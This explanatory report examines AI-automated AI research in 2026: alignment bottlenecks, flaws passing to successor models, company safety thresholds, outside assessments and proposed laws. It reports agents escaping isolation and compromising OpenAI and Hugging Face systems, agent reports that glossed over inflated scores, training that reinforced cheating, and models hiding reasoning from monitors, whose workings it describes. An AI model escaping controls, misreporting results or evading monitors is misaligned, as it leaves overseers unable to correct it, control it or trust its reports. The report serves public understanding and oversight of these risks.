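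Suppose agents make capability research ten times as fast. They also make half of alignment research ten times as fast, because that half has a reliable score, but they cannot speed up the other half. By Amdahl's law, alignment research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. In one year, a company using these agents would make ten years' worth of progress on capabilities and less than two years' worth on alignment. It could give alignment a larger share of its agents, but the extra agents would not help much with the other half.

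The agents might also be misaligned themselves. An agent with goals of its own could withhold its best ideas or build a monitoring tool with a hidden weakness. Less dramatic faults could also do harm. In Epoch AI's search for a new training method, for example, the agents' reports glossed over the lucky repeats that had inflated their scores. A company that relied on a report like that to judge a model's safety could approve a dangerous model.

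Kahn finds a related circularity in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, which means responding to the risks of powerful AI by building more of it. A company could try to avoid this circularity by starting with agents too weak to deceive their checkers and using them to help check slightly stronger ones. Every check would then have to work, because a model that deceived its checkers might help to check the next model.

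### Is checking easier than producing?

Supporters of automated alignment research can reply that people don't need to invent a good method to recognise one. A crossword is easier to check than to solve, and a person may be able to follow an argument that only an AI system would have thought of.

Some kinds of work are easier to check than others. Checking clearly works for formal proofs but only partly for code, since Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Checking can also fail for research papers, as when peer reviewers accepted one by the AI Scientist-v2 without noticing that its training and test data overlapped.

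Alignment is harder still because the most important claims concern situations nobody has tested. Even a thousand examples of good behaviour do not prove that a model is safe, though a single example of dangerous behaviour disproves it. Pachocki wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe people are watching, and a test that the model recognises as a test cannot check that. People and AI reviewers may therefore be good at rejecting bad alignment methods but unable to tell whether the remaining ones are good enough.

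Even when checking work is much easier than producing it, people may have too much to check. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays per staff workday. If checking their work took a tenth as long as producing it, checking would take up 31% of the staff's time. With ten times as many agents, it would take more than three times as many hours as the staff work. People would then have to check a sample or leave most of the checking to other AI systems, whose reliability would also need checking.

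### How flaws could pass to a successor

An agent that helps build its successor may write training examples, choose settings or program the graders that reward good answers. Its flaws can affect all of this work even if it intends no harm. For example, an agent that fails to recognise a certain kind of cheating could write a grader that rewards it, and the successor would learn to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna was a small step toward this role.

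Anthropic warns that misalignment, which is rare in today's models, could become more common and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control. It also thinks that capable, well-aligned models could instead find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to stop development if they can't find any. A company might not have the tools to tell which of these was happening.

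A simple calculation shows what decides the outcome. Suppose each flaw in a model leads to an average of 1.5 flaws in its successor, unless someone finds and removes it first:

| Share of flaws removed in each generation | Change per generation | Flaws after five generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 25% fewer | 24% of the original number |
| One third | None | The original number |
| One fifth | 20% more | 2.5 times the original number |

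The 1.5 is an invented figure, and some real flaws matter far more than others. But faster development could move a company down the table, because it would have less time to find flaws in each generation before starting the next.

The best evidence so far that flaws can carry over comes from training that people designed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, that this may have contributed to an internal model's misbehaviour that summer, and that staff did not escalate some early warnings. If agents had designed and supervised the training, fewer people would have been in a position to notice problems.

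### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are separate environments for running software. The company later restored the service with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued.

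OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move to more secure environments. Automated detectors now watched for signs of misbehaviour and passed suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

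This monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the agents it covers. An AI company whose agents needed 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more to monitor them. That is expensive, but much cheaper than paying people to read everything the agents do.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI limited work on it to higher-security environments. Over the next week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

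A restriction on one kind of model therefore did little to reduce the total amount of training, at least for a week. It may still have slowed progress, since experiments on weaker models are probably worth less to the company than those they replaced. OpenAI suggests that debates about the pace of AI should cover how best to use the compute freed by new controls. A company could use it for safety research or for capability research that the controls don't cover.

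The August safeguards did not prevent another escape in September, when an agent got unauthorized internet access during a test. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the earlier improvements were insufficient. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger defences and the resumption of frontier training.

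Companies also need to know what their agents are trying to do, because better isolation will not solve the whole problem. Many models write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI tries to reward only the result of this reasoning, not its content, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide bad intentions. Monitors can then read the reasoning for warning signs.

Pachocki reports that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Companies might slow down in response, or they might continue with agents they understand less well.

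### How a small lead could grow in private

If automated research made progress accelerate, it could also widen the gap between companies. Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, with one three months behind the other, and the leader's algorithmic efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of its rival's for three levels of total feedback from better AI to further improvement:

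| Leader's gain in efficiency since the start | Feedback of 0.8 | Feedback of 1 | Feedback of 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The lead is always three months, but that is a bigger advantage when progress is accelerating. If feedback is below 1, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it is now, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. The calculation leaves out the ways rivals learn from each other, such as through published papers and staff who change jobs. These would narrow the gap, though agents do not change employers and a company can keep their discoveries secret.

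Outsiders might not notice a growing lead, because a company can use a model for research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic's researchers were reporting large gains from Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before its release in April. The model mainly responsible for the July events at OpenAI was a research model that the company never meant to release. Public benchmarks do not cover models while they are private, and companies do not publish most of the data on staff, compute and algorithms that would reveal an acceleration.

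A company that keeps a model private gives up the revenue it would earn from customers. It could avoid most of that loss by selling an older model and keeping the newest for research.

Power could also become more concentrated within a company. Its leaders currently need hundreds of skilled people to build a new model, and those people can object, refuse or resign. Chan and colleagues warn that if a company had far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside.

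AI could also greatly increase how much a small group can do outside research. Anthropic predicts that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This would help an understaffed public service, but it would also let a small group run mass surveillance or write propaganda tailored to each person. Most of this remains a prediction, and people at AI companies still make the important research decisions.

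### Less time to respond

Finding problems quickly does not help much if people cannot fix them as quickly. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Glasswing security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. The bottleneck has already moved from finding them to fixing them. Until someone fixes a vulnerability, an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

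Governments and other institutions could fall behind in the same way. If AI research became ten times as fast, the field would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace while a government spent two years passing a law. Workers might also lose their jobs to AI faster than they could retrain. Chan and colleagues add that time pressure could lead governments to adopt poorly designed rules, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

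The order in which new AI abilities arrive matters, as well as how fast they arrive. For example, AI that helped people make biological weapons would be less dangerous if governments already had AI that could predict such attacks. Automated research could reduce the danger by speeding up defences, but would increase it if it sped up weapons more. Chan and colleagues do not know which to expect. They add that rapid progress might persuade governments to act, and better forecasting could help them choose what to do.

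Life outside AI companies would probably change more slowly than the technology. As Anthropic points out, greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner. These delays would give people more time to adapt to AI in daily life. They could also make changes inside AI companies easier to overlook, since hospitals, schools and most workplaces might seem much the same for months after research began to accelerate.

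## Company thresholds and government rules

Some AI companies have tried to decide in advance what they will do when their models become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies, a practice that began in September 2023. Such a policy typically defines a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm. The company tests its models for that level of ability and commits to safeguards once a model reaches it.

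For biological weapons or hacking, companies worry mostly about what outsiders might do with a model, but the main user of automated research is the company itself. Safeguards that begin when a model goes on sale could therefore come months too late.

### Three companies' definitions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when Google has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the "automation" level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. An agent that could replace the team that writes kernels but not the one that designs new architectures would presumably not reach the automation level.

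Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each level, in case a model crosses it before the next assessment. For most dangers, testers have to allow for outsiders who might put more effort into getting results from a model than Google did. Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so for these two levels it can also use data on its own progress.

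At the acceleration level, Google recommends security that would prevent any one person from accessing the model's weights alone. At the automation level, it calls for much stricter isolation, which it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either level or puts one to high-risk use internally. It does not require a safety case for further development, so it could keep training a successor while working on one, although using the existing model to build that successor might count as high-risk internal use.

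Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. By those findings, Argon has reached neither level.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model is "High" in self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research agent, or lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its three GPT-5.6 models was High in self-improvement, though it treated all of them as High in cybersecurity and biology. Two months later it announced its automated research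 intern. Both statements can be true, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but neither definition includes a test for telling an intern from a mid-career engineer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting it requires two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe, or expect to observe, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, the automation of research must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to extra compute or other inputs.

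| Threshold | What the company does at that level | Latest finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, acceleration | Tighter security; safety case before release or high-risk internal use | October 2026: no significant end-to-end acceleration |
| Google, automation | The same, with much stricter security | October 2026: people remain involved |
| OpenAI, High | Stronger security | July 2026: GPT-5.6 below it |
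| OpenAI, Critical | Stops development until it has adequate safeguards | July 2026: GPT-5.6 below it |
| Anthropic, progress doubled | Responds flexibly, with no automatic halt | November 2026: met, based on expected future models |

A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's lower one. It would still be far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical, the only level in the table that calls for a halt.

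### Can a company tell when it has crossed a threshold?

Benchmarks measure what a model can do on particular tasks, and only indirectly how much faster research goes. Their results also depend on whether a company's private models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with only Anthropic's public models, someone could argue that progress was steady apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that argument much harder to defend. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

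Staff surveys are worse evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

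Measuring the pace of progress directly is better, but even this can leave the answer open. METR's assessment inside Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled, is the most thorough attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

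| Calculation | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A threshold of 2 falls inside the first two ranges, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below it. METR's overall judgment is also about 2, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

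The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's second condition requires only that automation be a plausible cause, so whether to use 1.9 or 1.7 depends on how the condition is interpreted.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra's reasoning also implies that a threshold based on overall progress is crossed late. Suppose better algorithms and growing training compute each supply half of the growth in capability. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour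 increases, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which rises to roughly ten because faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, though people in earlier studies overestimated such gains. Either way, AI would have transformed the work of individual researchers well before the company's overall progress doubled. A company that wanted an earlier warning could set a second threshold on research labour, which is even harder to measure.

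### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

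In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's grounds as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and judged that it did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

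The two judgments are consistent because Anthropic's definition covers both expected and observed progress. Counting expected progress gives a company time to prepare safeguards, but it also makes the decision a forecast, which outsiders can hardly check without the company's internal data.

### Who checks the companies?

A company that assesses its own models has an incentive to find that they are still below a threshold. Outside reviewers can correct for this, but how much they can learn depends on their access.

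In October, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A safety argument based on limited capability gets weaker with every generation of models, and automated research would weaken it faster.

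Anthropic could have vetoed this review but made no redactions. The review covered the most carefully argued part of the company's case, the misalignment argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), which is built from eight numbered claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, describes the part on automated research as less formalized.

Six METR staff now have access much like that of Anthropic's employees. When Anthropic announced this on 15 October, it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners,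 who have a legal right to the records they need, these assessors depend on the companies' consent.

Assessors can get better access without the public getting better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help rivals do the same. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question about which even the people who saw everything were very unsure.

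Companies could avoid the problem by reporting confidentially to a government, as Chan and colleagues suggested. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full assessment without giving it to competitors.

### From voluntary policies to law

Google's framework contains only a modest promise to inform governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. Google decides whether the risk is unmitigated and which information is relevant.

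California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models they never release. But each company writes its own policy, so the law can enforce the company's threshold but doesn't ensure that the threshold is a good one.

OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Tracking would help most if every company had to report the same things, such as the automation metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed. At present, a doubling at Anthropic and a "substantial" acceleration at Google could mean the same thing or quite different things.

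Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early and how firmly the government could act:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
| --- | --- |
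| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would not by itself do much to limit automated research, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. Limits on the growth of capabilities would apply to the research itself, but a regulator would need to measure that growth. METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, so a company near the limit could dispute almost any finding.

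Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If progress continued at twice its earlier rate, companies would make as much progress in that time as they previously made in three years.

National laws also leave out foreign developers. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These subjects overlap with the company policies but do not include a limit on the pace of development.

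### Could companies slow down together?

Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop training any model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe, even if competitors made no such promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

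Anthropic still thinks that more time would probably be good for the world, if a slowdown could be made to work. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic sets out the conditions for a meaningful slowdown or pause:

- Several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
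- Each of them can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

If other frontier developers verifiably slowed down or paused, Anthropic expects that it would too.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic compares the problem to arms control, where countries have verified agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use also have many ordinary uses. A company that secretly continued while others stopped might also take the lead. Earlier verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long.

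Automated research makes the problem even harder. Inspectors might be able to spot a very large training run, but research agents run on the same kind of chips as a company's commercial models. If a pause covered only the largest training runs, agents could keep improving algorithms in small trials, and companies could use those improvements as soon as the pause ended.

A company could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops for six months, while its closest rival continues at its usual pace. The rival catches up after three months and then takes the lead, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only three months, and would do so even if it lasted a year.

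This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. The calculation also leaves out what a company could do with the time, such as catching up on safety research or persuading governments that the danger was real. OpenAI's two-week pause of some training in July showed that a company can stop part of its work without waiting for its rivals, though the pause was a response to a security failure.

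Mowshowitz argues that the current pace is avoidable, since governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own does not apply to a law that binds every American developer, because no domestic rival could then take the lead. Foreign developers could still catch up, so the case against such a law depends on how far behind they are and whether their governments would agree to similar limits.

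Anthropic's offer is also weaker than the promise it withdrew. It says only that it "expects" it would pause, and it has not specified what evidence of a rival's pause would be enough. Until companies or governments agree on what evidence is enough, each developer can sincerely support a joint slowdown without slowing its own work.
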